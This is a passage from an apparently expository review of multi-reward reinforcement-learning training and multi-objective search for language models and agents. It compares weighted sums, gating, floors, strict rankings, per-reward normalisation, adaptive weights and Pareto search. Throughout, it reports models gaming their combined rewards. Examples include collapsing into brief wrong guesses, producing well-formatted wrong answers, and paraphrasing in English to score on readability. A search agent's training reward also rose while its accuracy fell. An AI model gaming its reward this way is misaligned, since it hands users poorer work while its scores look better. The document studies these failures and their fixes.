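With the negative-answer reward, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 nearly preserved the 4B model's results but ruined the 1.7B model's. Starting accuracy cannot explain the difference, because the 4B model was slightly less accurate before training (4.9% in a single attempt, compared with 6.8%). The 4B model may have learned to solve problems early enough that most groups contained correct answers, but the experiments do not test this. Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary reward weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the 1.7B model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%.

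Scoring the finished models with both sums shows which runs contradict the premise. The table below covers the 4B model with the brevity reward. The last two columns apply the weights to the model's accuracy and share of brief answers.

| Trained on | Correct in one attempt | Brief | Score with 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
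| Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 20.7% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Training with equal weights raised the equal-weight score well above what training on correctness alone achieved, so the optimisation worked as intended. But the model trained with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scored only 0.28 under those weights, while a model that never received the brevity reward scored 0.47. The same comparison on the 1.7B model with the negative-answer reward gives 0.12 for training with that reward and 0.28 for training without it.

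### Training without the division

A natural response is to drop step 4, as a GRPO variant called Dr.GRPO does. Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO with equal weights, and it collapsed almost as completely, with a pass@4 of 0.212 for the 4B model with the brevity reward. Their first theorem predicts this, because an equal-weight sum favours guessing with or without division by the spread. They did not test Dr.GRPO with a small weight, where their calculations suggest it would help.

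Results from other teams are mixed. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with the division and an extra reward for accurate predictions, and their success rate fell to 0%. Removing the division raised it to 51.6%, close to the 52.6% of agents trained with neither. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%, which suggests that those groups caused much of the drop. Each figure comes from a single run. In *GDPO* (2026), by contrast, removing the division from training on tool use cut the share of correctly formatted answers from 76% to 0%, averaged over five runs, and the format reward never improved.

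Division can distort training even when there is only one reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a forecasting model with scoring rules under which the best strategy is to report one's true probabilities. With the division, the model's forecasts became overconfident and its scores worsened, though the outcome it rated most likely was right about as often.

### Minimums, constraints and penalties

Several more complex rules also failed. Li and colleagues tried the minimum of the two rewards, which rewards only answers that are both correct and brief, so their first theorem doesn't cover it. Training with the minimum still produced nine-token guesses, with a pass@4 of 0.219 on the 4B model. About 20% of these guesses were right, whereas the model trained on correctness alone gave a correct and brief answer only 12% of the time, so guessing was the easier way to get both rewards. The gate described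 below reached 33%, so a higher rate was possible. With the negative-answer reward, the minimum could give a reward on only about 5% of the problems. The smaller model stalled at 0.387 and the larger one collapsed to 0.051.

They also tried a Lagrangian rule, which adjusts the auxiliary weight during training so that at least half of the answers earn the auxiliary reward. Once more than half did, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps and the model trained on correctness alone, but the model did not recover. With the brevity reward, the 4B model's pass@4 was 0.222, presumably because a model that only writes guesses has no worked solutions for training to reinforce. The rule was a poor fit for the negative-answer reward because requiring half of all answers to be negative rules out high accuracy.

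A penalty for moving away from the original model did not help at either strength tested. The weak penalty allowed the collapse, and the strong one stopped the model from learning much. Standardising each reward separately before adding them also ended in guessing.

### A gate on correctness

Li and colleagues propose a rule that they call trust-anchored gating. It pays the auxiliary reward only when the answer earns the primary one:

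reward = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

R_P is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, R_A is 1 if the answer meets the auxiliary goal and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 1, the value used in the main tests, a wrong answer earns 0 however brief it is, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct brief answer earns 1.

They prove in their second theorem that, in the three-strategy model, training with GRPO on this reward always ends in the strategy of working problems out, provided that λ and ρ are above zero and η is below 1. A brief wrong answer now gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive. In a group with no correct answers, every reward is zero, so dividing by the standard deviation has no differences to magnify.

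The gate requires one reward to be designated as primary. Most users who weigh quality against cost and speed already know which one that is, but Li and colleagues offer a test for those who don't. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure its drift, meaning how unlikely its new answers would have been under the original model. They make the reward with the least drift primary, because they expect a reward with a shortcut to pull the model into behaviour it almost never showed before. Correctness caused the least drift in every setting, and the auxiliary rewards caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much. The test assumes that at least one reward has no such shortcut, and low drift does not guarantee that a reward reflects what the user wants.

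With the brevity reward, the gated 4B model had a pass@4 of 0.581, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. The gated 1.7B model had a pass@4 of 0.453, and its answers were 33% shorter. With the negative-answer reward, both models did about as well as with correctness alone. So did both programming models, and with the 60-millisecond reward their programs also ran 11% to 14% faster. When the mathematics models were trained on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, adding the rewards with equal weights left both models under 2% accurate. With the gate, the 1.7B model was 25.5% accurate and the 4B model 45.2%.

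Rewarding brevity still lowered accuracy. The 4B model's accuracy in a single attempt fell from 50.3% to 43.8%, and the two Llama models, both at 76.6% when trained on correctness alone, fell to 65.7% and 62.7%. The second theorem cannot predict such losses, because it assumes that guessing and working out the answer are equally likely to produce a response that is both correct and brief. Suppose a model can write brief answers that are right 60% of the time or long ones that are right 90% of the time. With λ at 1, the brief answers earn 0.6 on average and the long ones 0.45, so the gate favours the less accurate method. A gated reward therefore still trades some accuracy for brevity, at a rate that depends on λ. In the one setting where Li and colleagues varied λ, from 0.25 to 4, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, which is below the 31.0% from correctness alone but far from collapse.

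Dividing by the spread also still affects groups in which every answer is correct, and it can make training push harder against a slightly long correct answer than against a wrong answer in another group. If seven of eight correct answers are brief and one is long, the long one has an advantage of −2.65 whatever the value of λ. A wrong answer in a group that is half right and half wrong, with no brief answers, has an advantage of only −1. *CONCUR* (2026) gives a similar example for a gated score whose parts are standardised separately. A correct answer whose auxiliary score is slightly below that of seven others gets −2.47, while a wrong answer in a mixed group gets −1.87.

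The gate also doesn't limit brevity to correct answers. On the 1.7B model, brief wrong answers rose from 7% of all answers when only correctness was rewarded to 39% with the gate, even though they earned no reward. The total share of wrong answers rose by only about three percentage points, so the model would probably have got most of these problems wrong at greater length. Shorter wrong answers save money, but they may leave a reader with less working to check.

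All of these rewards were artificial and binary, and the models were small by current standards. Li and colleagues also leave open what to do when several rewards deserve priority.

### A search agent that stopped finding answers

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar decline outside a controlled experiment. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The agent gained points for overlap between its answer and the reference answer, and for grounding, meaning that the retrieved passages supported what it wrote. It lost points for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

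At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to around 0.50, grounding had reached about 88%, and the agent needed only about one search per question. Around step 1,302 its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Doubling the limit only delayed the collapse to step 1,416. Verma concludes that the cause was the sum itself, which rewarded good habits whether or not the answer was right, and that changing the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere.

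Verma's remedy resembles the gate above but opens gradually. It multiplies the four other parts by F × σ(F), where F is the overlap with the reference answer and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. The best agents in the project used this reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) applies the same idea to a bonus for searching more. Its agent receives the bonus only if the answer earns some credit, because an unconditional bonus could encourage pointless searches.

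Verma's figures are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. The same version of the project's best agent scored 30.8% and 23.1% in two later evaluations, each with 500 questions per dataset, and that unexplained gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. In a later comparison, an agent trained on an ungated sum also did not collapse, though it performed worse than the gated one. An agent trained on answer overlap alone collapsed at around step 600 and searched far more than it needed to, so the extra rewards had benefits as well as risks.

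Verma also warns that a gate cannot help an agent that almost never succeeds, because the gate then blocks nearly all the other rewards and leaves the agent little to learn from. Such an agent first needs easier problems, partial credit or worked examples to imitate. The second theorem has the same limit, since it requires a primary success rate above zero.

### Selecting without training

A search that only selects among finished candidates does not compute advantages, so it never divides by a group's spread, and a weight of 0.1 counts as 0.1 in every comparison. Among the three 4B models in the table above, a search with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would choose the one trained on correctness alone, even though training with those weights produced a guesser. With equal weights, the search would also choose a guesser. Small weights therefore lose their effect only in training, but the sum can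 rank the wrong candidate first in both training and search.

Two kinds of search resemble the training problem more closely. In the first, no candidate solves any task, so cost and time decide the ranking however small their weights, and the do-nothing agent wins. In the second, the scores use min–max normalisation, so even a one-cent gap between the cheapest and most expensive candidates changes the total score by the full cost weight. Unlike GRPO, min–max normalisation preserves the ratio between the weights.

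## Other scoring rules: floors, gates, rankings and changing weights

Instead of a plain sum, a user can gate the score on correctness, set a minimum for quality, rank the components strictly, multiply them, normalise each one separately, or let the weights change during training. Most of these rules still contain exchange rates between components, although the rates are harder to see than in a sum.

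### A quality floor

A floor sets the lowest acceptable quality q₀ and then looks for the cheapest candidate that reaches it:

minimise cost(x) subject to quality(x) ≥ q₀

The do-nothing agent fails any floor above zero, however much it saves. A floor can also select candidates in the dents of a Pareto front. In the robotics comparison, a floor of 50% selects GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort, and a floor of 54% selects Sol at maximum effort, which no weighted sum could rank first. Iteration 10 of SICA, which also lost under every set of positive weights, is the fastest version with an average quality of at least 0.595.

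The rule gives no credit for quality above the floor and rejects any candidate that falls even slightly below it. With a floor of 50%, an agent that solves 49.9% of its tasks for a cent each loses to one that solves 50.1% for $10 each. If no candidate reaches the floor, the rule cannot rank them.

Noise is a particular problem because minimising cost pushes agents' success rates down towards the floor. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 45%, the floor is 50%, and the test has 50 questions. The agent passes by luck about 28% of the time. If a search tries ten such agents on separate samples of questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 96%. If at least one does pass, and these agents are cheaper than the ones that really meet the floor, the search will pick one of them.

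### The price behind a floor

A floor seems to spare the user from putting a price on quality, but it implies one. The usual way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

L(x, λ) = −cost(x) + λ(quality(x) − q₀)

For a fixed λ, λq₀ is the same for every candidate, so maximising L means maximising λ·quality − cost. This is a fixed-weight score with λ as the weight on quality. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same derivation to turn two constraints into penalties with fixed coefficients for GRPO training.

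The multiplier is easy to calculate for the robotics setups if a team may split its tasks between them. For any floor between 45.8% and 52.5%, the cheapest mixture is Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Sol at medium effort, and each extra repair costs $0.13/0.067, or $1.94. Between 52.5% and 56.5%, the cheapest mixture is Sol at medium effort with Claude Opus 5.5, and each extra repair costs $0.24/0.04, or $6. The winner of the weighted sum changed at these same prices. A team that raised its floor from 52% to 53% would increase the cost of its last repair from $1.94 to $6, perhaps without noticing.

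A fixed multiplier does not always reproduce the floor, though. At a price of $1.94, Sonnet, Sol and every mixture of them tie, and at any other price a mixture scores worse than one of the two, so no price makes the mixture that meets a 50% floor the only best choice. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must accumulate several rewards up to set thresholds, and no linear combination of the rewards leads to the best policy. The paper's solution is to keep changing the multipliers while the agent acts and to include them in what the agent observes. A dispatcher could do something similar with the repairs by raising the price of failure whenever the running success rate fell below 50% and lowering it whenever the rate rose above 50%. The tasks would then alternate between Sonnet and Sol in roughly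 the proportion needed to meet the floor.

Budgets work the same way as floors. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) replaces a limit on how often a controller may call each language model with a penalty for each call. A user can raise the penalty if the controller exceeds the limit. The paper acknowledges that the penalty and the limit are not strictly equivalent.

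### Thresholds during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on rewards that imitate human judgements. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a constrained version, in which training maximises one reward while the others must reach set minimums. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) also uses thresholds to stop rewards from rising too far.

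The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched a reference in wording, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used an average of other text metrics instead. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell. They call the reward value where it peaked the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately.

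In their main methods, the model stays as close as possible to its original behaviour while each reward reaches its proxy point. The weight μ on a reward changes with the shortfall:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(θ − v))

Here v is the current average reward, θ is the threshold and η is the step size. The weight grows while the reward is below its threshold and shrinks once the reward is above it. Even at a weight of zero, the reward can keep rising as a side effect of improving the other reward, a risk that Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tried a version that holds each reward at its threshold, in which the weight can become negative.

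The researchers report better evaluation scores with these methods, but finding the proxy points requires a measure closer to true quality than the rewards are. One of their procedures needs several full training runs, and the other searches for the points during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward and also needed a "gold" model to locate the threshold. A team with such a measure could instead stop training when true quality began to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that stopping early works badly with several rewards, because each one stops being useful at a different value.

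In the later tests by Li and colleagues, a constraint with an adjustable multiplier did not prevent the collapse into guessing. That constraint required brevity, so the result does not show how well a floor on correctness would work. Such a floor would also have a weakness under GRPO, because even a huge multiplier on correctness has no effect when every attempt in a group fails.

### A strict ranking

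A strict, or lexicographic, ranking compares candidates on quality first, uses cost only to break ties in quality, and uses time only to break ties in both. No saving in cost or time can then offset a loss of quality, so the do-nothing agent ranks below any agent that solves at least one task.

But a strict ranking also lets the smallest gain in quality outweigh any amount of time or money. In the robotics comparison, an agent that succeeded in one more of its 708 attempts than Opus did would rank higher, even if each attempt cost $500 and took a week. That one extra success could easily be luck. Cost and time would also hardly ever count, because they only break exact ties in quality, which are rare when quality is an average over many tasks.

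An obvious fix, treating small differences in quality as ties and breaking them on cost, can make the ranking circular. Suppose quality differences under three percentage points count as ties, and three agents solve 50%, 52% and 54% of tasks at $1, $2 and $3. The first beats the second on cost, the second beats the third on cost, and the third beats the first on quality. A search that switches to any agent that beats its current one could cycle through the three forever. Rounding quality into fixed bands prevents this, but the edge of each band then acts like a floor.

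For a fixed list of candidates, a large enough weight on quality picks the same winner as a strict ranking, apart from ties in quality. For example, any price of failure above $6 puts Opus first. The two methods differ when new candidates keep arriving, because at any finite price of failure, some candidate will eventually save enough to outweigh a small loss of quality.

### Multiplying instead of adding

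A multiplicative score is the product of the components:

S(x) = quality × cheapness × speed

When the measures are multiplied together, an agent that does nothing scores zero because its quality is zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the exchange rates between measures are constant in relative terms. For example, doubling quality offsets halving cheapness, whether quality rises from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

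Multiplying the components also means that a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero, which users may not intend. Under SICA's limits, a perfect answer that costs $10 has a cheapness of zero, so it would score no better than no answer. An agent with a quality of 0.1 and a cheapness of 0.9 would tie with one that had a quality of 0.9 and a cheapness of 0.1.

For rewards that are either 0 or 1, the product equals the minimum. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses the minimum of three such rewards, for format, length and diversity. A response that misses one requirement gets the same zero as one that misses all three, so training cannot reward partial progress. Using the minimum suits requirements that are mandatory and that the model already meets fairly often.

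A gate multiplies by quality but turns the other components into a bonus, so a low value reduces the score without erasing it. SICA's versions show what this changes. Let cheapness and speed be the bracketed cost and time terms in SICA's formula. A gated score is then

G = score × (1 + 0.5 × cheapness + 0.5 × speed) / 2

The table is only an illustration. It applies the formula to published averages and ignores timeouts. Nobody has run SICA's search with this rule.

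| Version | Mean quality | SICA's sum | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Iteration 0 | 0.498 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Iteration 10 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.520 |
| Iteration 12 | 0.593 | 0.670 | 0.518 |
| Iteration 14 | 0.620 | 0.657 | 0.525 |
| Iteration 15 | 0.633 | 0.678 | 0.546 |

The do-nothing agent's score falls to zero, and iteration 14 now beats iteration 12, though by less than the noise in the benchmarks. This reversal does not really depend on the gate. At iteration 14's figures, an extra solution is worth about $55 in the gated score, compared with $20 in SICA's sum, and a plain sum would also put iteration 14 ahead if a solution were worth more than about $39. But even at $55, a plain sum would rank the do-nothing agent above an agent that had iteration 0's cost and time but solved fewer than about 11% of its problems. Only the gate prevents this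 regardless of the dollar value placed on a solution.

The gate works properly only if the user scores each attempt before averaging. Suppose an agent solves half of its problems at $4 and 200 seconds each, and gives up at once on the rest. Its averages are $2 and 100 seconds, which give a gated score of 0.43. Scoring each attempt separately gives 0.37, because the quick failures now score zero.

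A gate also cannot correct a benchmark that gives credit for empty answers. With a gate, the trivial agent would still score higher than the GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's airline tasks.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards for each answer and then normalises the total. As Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show, this gives more influence to rewards that vary more. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the resulting advantages have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with them, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

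A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ

Both correlations are then about 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO to translate English into Japanese learned instead to paraphrase the text in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO training, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO training. A language model judge rated the MO-GRPO model's Chinese translations above the original model's 71.7% of the time, and the GRPO model's above the original's 33.2% of the time.

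Two simpler remedies worked almost as well. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut GRPO's non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. In the Japanese task, rescaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation from earlier data also prevented the failure. The rescaled score is still a fixed-weight sum, so the failure in that task came from the rewards' units, not from keeping the weights constant. Fixed scales require a preliminary run, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that they can cause instability when the data change.

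Equal influence is a poor default when the components differ in importance. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one is correct and a different one is a cent cheaper than the rest. Each gets an advantage of 2.65 on the component where it beats the others and −0.38 on the other component, so being a cent cheaper counts as much as being the only correct answer. Ichihara and colleagues list equal coefficients as a limitation and suggest adding weights. Separate normalisation also doesn't correct for one reward being easier to earn than another, and in Li and colleagues' tests, MO-GRPO was one of the methods that led to guessing.

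*GDPO* also normalises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by the user's weights, adds them, and normalises the totals across the whole training batch. This is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. If one of two answers earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both.

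The paper also tests gating the brevity reward on correctness, so that only correct answers earn it. The sum of the two rewards is then correctness × (1 + brevity), the same form as the rescoring of SICA. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, with a length target of 4,000 tokens.

| Brevity reward | Training | Accuracy | Answers over the target |
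|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For correct short answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of the gate and separate normalisation beat the untrained model's accuracy. Without the gate, GDPO left all three mathematics models below their untrained accuracy on AIME, although their answers were much shorter. Halving the weight on brevity in this ungated version barely changed the share of long answers, which rose clearly only at a quarter of the original weight. With the gate, lowering the weight steadily increased that share, as a user would expect.

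### Weights that change during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, blame the failure of fixed weights on what they call profile aliasing, where a sum gives the same score to quite different sets of results. With equal weights on accuracy, format and length, a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long scores 1, and so does a wrong answer that is well formatted but too long. Any exchange rate between measures produces such ties by design. They become harmful when one kind of result is much easier to reach and crowds out the others, as brief guesses did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

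The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3. Accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, while the combined reward for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The answers became much shorter, and soon most were wrong but had good format and length.

Their alternative, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights at regular intervals, by default after every step. For each of K components it multiplies three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1:

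wᵢ = K·Uᵢ / Σⱼ Uⱼ, where Uᵢ = Sᵢ·Vᵢ·Pᵢ

- Sᵢ = softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)) is larger when the component's average μᵢ is below the mean μ̄ of all the averages.
- Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ is larger when the component varies a lot relative to its average.
- Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ) is larger when the component's recent change Δᵢ is zero or negative.

The softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Suppose accuracy, format and length are all pass-or-fail, with steady averages of 0.1 for accuracy and 0.95 for each of the other two. The weight on accuracy becomes 2.87 and the other two become 0.07 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length then earns 0.13, compared with 2 if every weight were 1, and a correct answer that fails on both earns 2.87 instead of 1.

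The table gives Qwen3-4B's results, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. DRBO-delta is an earlier rule that raises the weights of the components that have recently improved most.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
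| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP has the highest accuracy, and fixed weights left the model much less accurate than before training. But fixed weights beat AMRP on the equal-weight average, 75.35 to 66.75. That average is essentially the sum that the fixed-weight run was trained to raise, so it favours that run in any comparison. A user would prefer AMRP's result to the fixed-weight one only if accuracy had more than about 51% of the total weight, and to DRBO-delta's only if it had more than 73%. A team choosing between scoring rules therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from any of them, such as accuracy among models that meet a minimum for format.

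In the table, DRBO-delta is better than fixed weights on all three components, so its weighted sum is higher whatever the weights. The fixed-weight run therefore did not reach the highest available value of its own sum, which is further evidence against the third premise. But DRBO-delta is not a dependable alternative. On a second model, its equal-weight average was 42.45, compared with 70.49 for fixed weights and 70.97 for AMRP.

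Yuan and colleagues also tried weights in the ratio 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75, which puts half the total on accuracy, the same share that SICA gives to quality. Used as fixed weights, they produced an accuracy of 45.92, still below the untrained model. When AMRP used them as a lasting preference, accuracy was 60.19, about the same as the 60.72 it reached without any preference. The adaptive signals seem to have largely overridden the user's preference. Under the same weights, scaled to sum to one (one half, one quarter and one quarter), the fixed-weight model scores about 71.5 and either AMRP model about 65. If someone still prefers the more accurate model, those weights don't reflect the trade-offs they want.

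In the same experiments, GDPO with fixed equal weights reached an accuracy of 52.54, far above GRPO's 37.53 but below the untrained model's 55.92. Adding AMRP to GDPO raised accuracy to 57.24. AMRP helped most when the rewards conflicted. In question answering with citations, it raised a Llama model's correctness from 37.42 to 65.72 and its citation score from 81.00 to 85.39. In open-ended conversation, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, it added only about half a point.

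AMRP gives more weight to a component with a low average, on the assumption that the component needs it and can improve. Either part of that assumption can fail for quality, cost and time. A quality of 0.6 and a speed of 0.6 are comparable only because someone chose a time limit that made them so. Once an agent solves 90% of its tasks, the rule may start to push it towards speed that its user does not need. If a component's average cannot rise far, for example because only 5% of problems allow the reward, AMRP could keep raising its weight without improving it.

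*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights only when the training code detects a problem. The method compares answers along three learned dimensions of quality, normalises each separately, and tracks how much of the total variance each contributes. If one dimension's share grows well beyond its starting share, the code lowers its weight and limits how far the model can change. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 56.51% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, versus 41.92% for GRPO with a conventional single reward. The two runs used different reward models, so the difference in win rates does not isolate the effect of changing the weights.

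Umer and colleagues prove that their score ranks a balanced policy above one that exploits a single dimension if the second policy's weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain on that one. Any weighted sum does the same under that condition, so the protection still depends on choosing the right weights.

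## Searching with a Pareto front when the weights are already known

The rules in the previous section change the score that an optimiser tries to raise. A search can instead keep the weighted sum but use it only at the end. In each round, it can build on any candidate on the Pareto front, rather than only those with the highest sums. After the last round, the user applies the weights to the finished set and chooses one candidate to keep.

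Searching for a whole Pareto front looks wasteful to someone who already knows their weights, because it puts effort into trade-offs they would never pick. Chen and Li sampled 29 software-engineering papers that assumed known weights, and 25 of them used the weights in the search. The third premise of the case for fixed weights, that optimising a sum leads to the best available trade-off, supports this approach. If the premise holds, a search that uses the weighted sum throughout should score at least as well on that sum as a search that ignores it until the end.

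### The comparison

To find out, Chen and Li ran both kinds of search on 38 systems from three common software problems:

- Configuration tuning (10 systems) sets the options of a program such as a compiler or database, for example to reduce both delay and memory use.
- Service composition (13 workflows) picks a provider for each step of a workflow to reduce time and cost.
- Release planning (15 projects) picks which requested features to build next, balancing their importance to stakeholders against their cost.

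Thirty systems had two components and eight had three. For two components, the researchers used nine pairs of weights, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. For three, they used equal weights and three sets that put 0.8 on one component. They tested every combination under a limit on the number of candidates and, separately, under a limit on time. That makes 30 × 9 × 2 + 8 × 4 × 2 = 604 comparisons, each based on 100 runs per method.

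The researchers used two algorithms for Pareto search. NSGA-II keeps a population of candidates, combines and mutates them, and selects survivors mainly by dominance. MOEA/D covers the front by optimising for many sets of weights at once. For weighted search, the researchers tried four algorithms with four normalisation methods and used the best combination in each case. This favoured weighted search, because they chose the combination after seeing the results. They judged every result by the user's weights. Several earlier studies had judged results by how well they covered the whole front, which puts a search for a single point at a disadvantage.

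The table shows the 540 comparisons with two components.

| Pareto algorithm | Pareto search better | Of these, significant | Weighted search better | Of these, significant | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 421 | 377 | 75 | 38 | 44 |
| MOEA/D | 350 | 330 | 151 | 104 | 39 |

The study reports that Pareto search is significantly better in up to 77% of cases, but this counts all 421 of NSGA-II's wins, including those that weren't statistically significant. Significant wins make up about 70% of cases. The advantage was smaller with three components, such as speed, cost and quality, where NSGA-II won 34 of 64 comparisons and MOEA/D won 40.

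### Why ignoring the weights can help

Chen and Li illustrate one reason with five candidates, each measured on two objectives to be minimised. The weights are equal, so a candidate's score is the average of its two values.

| Candidate | First cost | Second cost | Weighted score | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.25 | 5.125 | none |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5 | C |
| C | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | none |
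| D | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 | none |
| E | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | none |

If the search can keep only four candidates, a weighted search discards E, which has the worst score, whereas a search based on dominance discards B, because C has the same second cost and a lower first cost. The best solution has a score of 4, and E is the candidate closest to it. Without E, the weighted search has only candidates around C, and small changes to those may never lead to the best solution. In that case C is a local optimum, which is better than everything near it but not the best available.

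Qian and colleagues raise this concern about agent harnesses. For example, a new way of debugging might help a harness solve more tasks but make it so slow that a weighted search discards it, even if a later edit could have made it faster.

A weighted sum picks the final winner here, so both methods were searching for the same point, and the convex-hull limit on weighted sums does not explain why Pareto search wins. Weighted search often failed to reach that point. In typical runs on a configuration problem and a service problem, it even ended on a candidate that the Pareto search's results dominated. A dominated candidate never has the highest sum, so these searches had stopped short of the maximum of their own score. This contradicts the third premise, even though the weights were not at fault.

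### Bounds that the search has not found yet

The other reason is normalisation. A user may choose weights based on the full range of each objective, but the early candidates in a search cover only part of it. Suppose the search minimises two objectives, the first ranging from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 10, and the user cares equally about both ranges. The weights on the raw values are then 10/11 and 1/11. If the early candidates cover the whole range of the first objective but only 9 to 10 on the second, the largest possible improvement on the first changes the score by 10/11, and the largest on the second by only 1/11. The search therefore concentrates on the first objective, and may move away from a balanced solution such as (0.5, 5) that the user would like best.

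This is why fixed bounds were not always the best method in Chen and Li's tests, even though they sound the most accurate. They worked well for release planning, but leaving the costs unscaled tended to work best for service composition. Rescaling each value v to v/(v + 1) was usually worst, because it squeezed service costs between 14.64 and 122.46 into the range from 0.94 to 0.99. Chen and Li recommend comparing methods on the problem at hand. If that takes too much computation, they suggest min–max normalisation with the lowest and highest values found so far, which was rarely the best method but never the worst. However, its exchange rates change whenever the search finds a new extreme.

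Part of Pareto search's advantage may come from this difficulty. The final scores used bounds from the results of all the runs, which a weighted search did not have while running. A user with dollar prices for errors and delays needs no bounds, and would benefit from Pareto search only where it avoids local optima. The study does not separate the effect of missing bounds from the effect of avoiding local optima.

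### GEPA's front over tasks

None of the 38 systems involved a language model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel. It describes a program that improves the prompts of a language-model system without changing the model. GEPA is short for Genetic-Pareto, and its Pareto front compares candidates by their quality scores on each task in a validation set, without considering speed or cost.

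The search repeats three steps until its budget runs out:

1. It picks a parent from the stored candidates and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. A language model reads the records of those runs, including any error messages, and rewrites one of the parent's prompts.
3. If the new version scores higher than its parent on the same batch, the search tests it on all the validation tasks and stores it.

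To pick a parent, GEPA finds the best score on each validation task and lists the candidates that achieved it. It removes any candidate that another one dominates, then draws one of the rest at random, with chances proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the best score. Suppose candidate P solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 out of four, Q solves 1 and 4, and R solves 1 and 2. P dominates R, so GEPA removes R. P has the best score on three tasks and Q on two, so GEPA picks P with 60% probability and Q with 40%. A search that always built on the candidate with the highest average would choose P every time and might never use the approach that let Q solve task 4.

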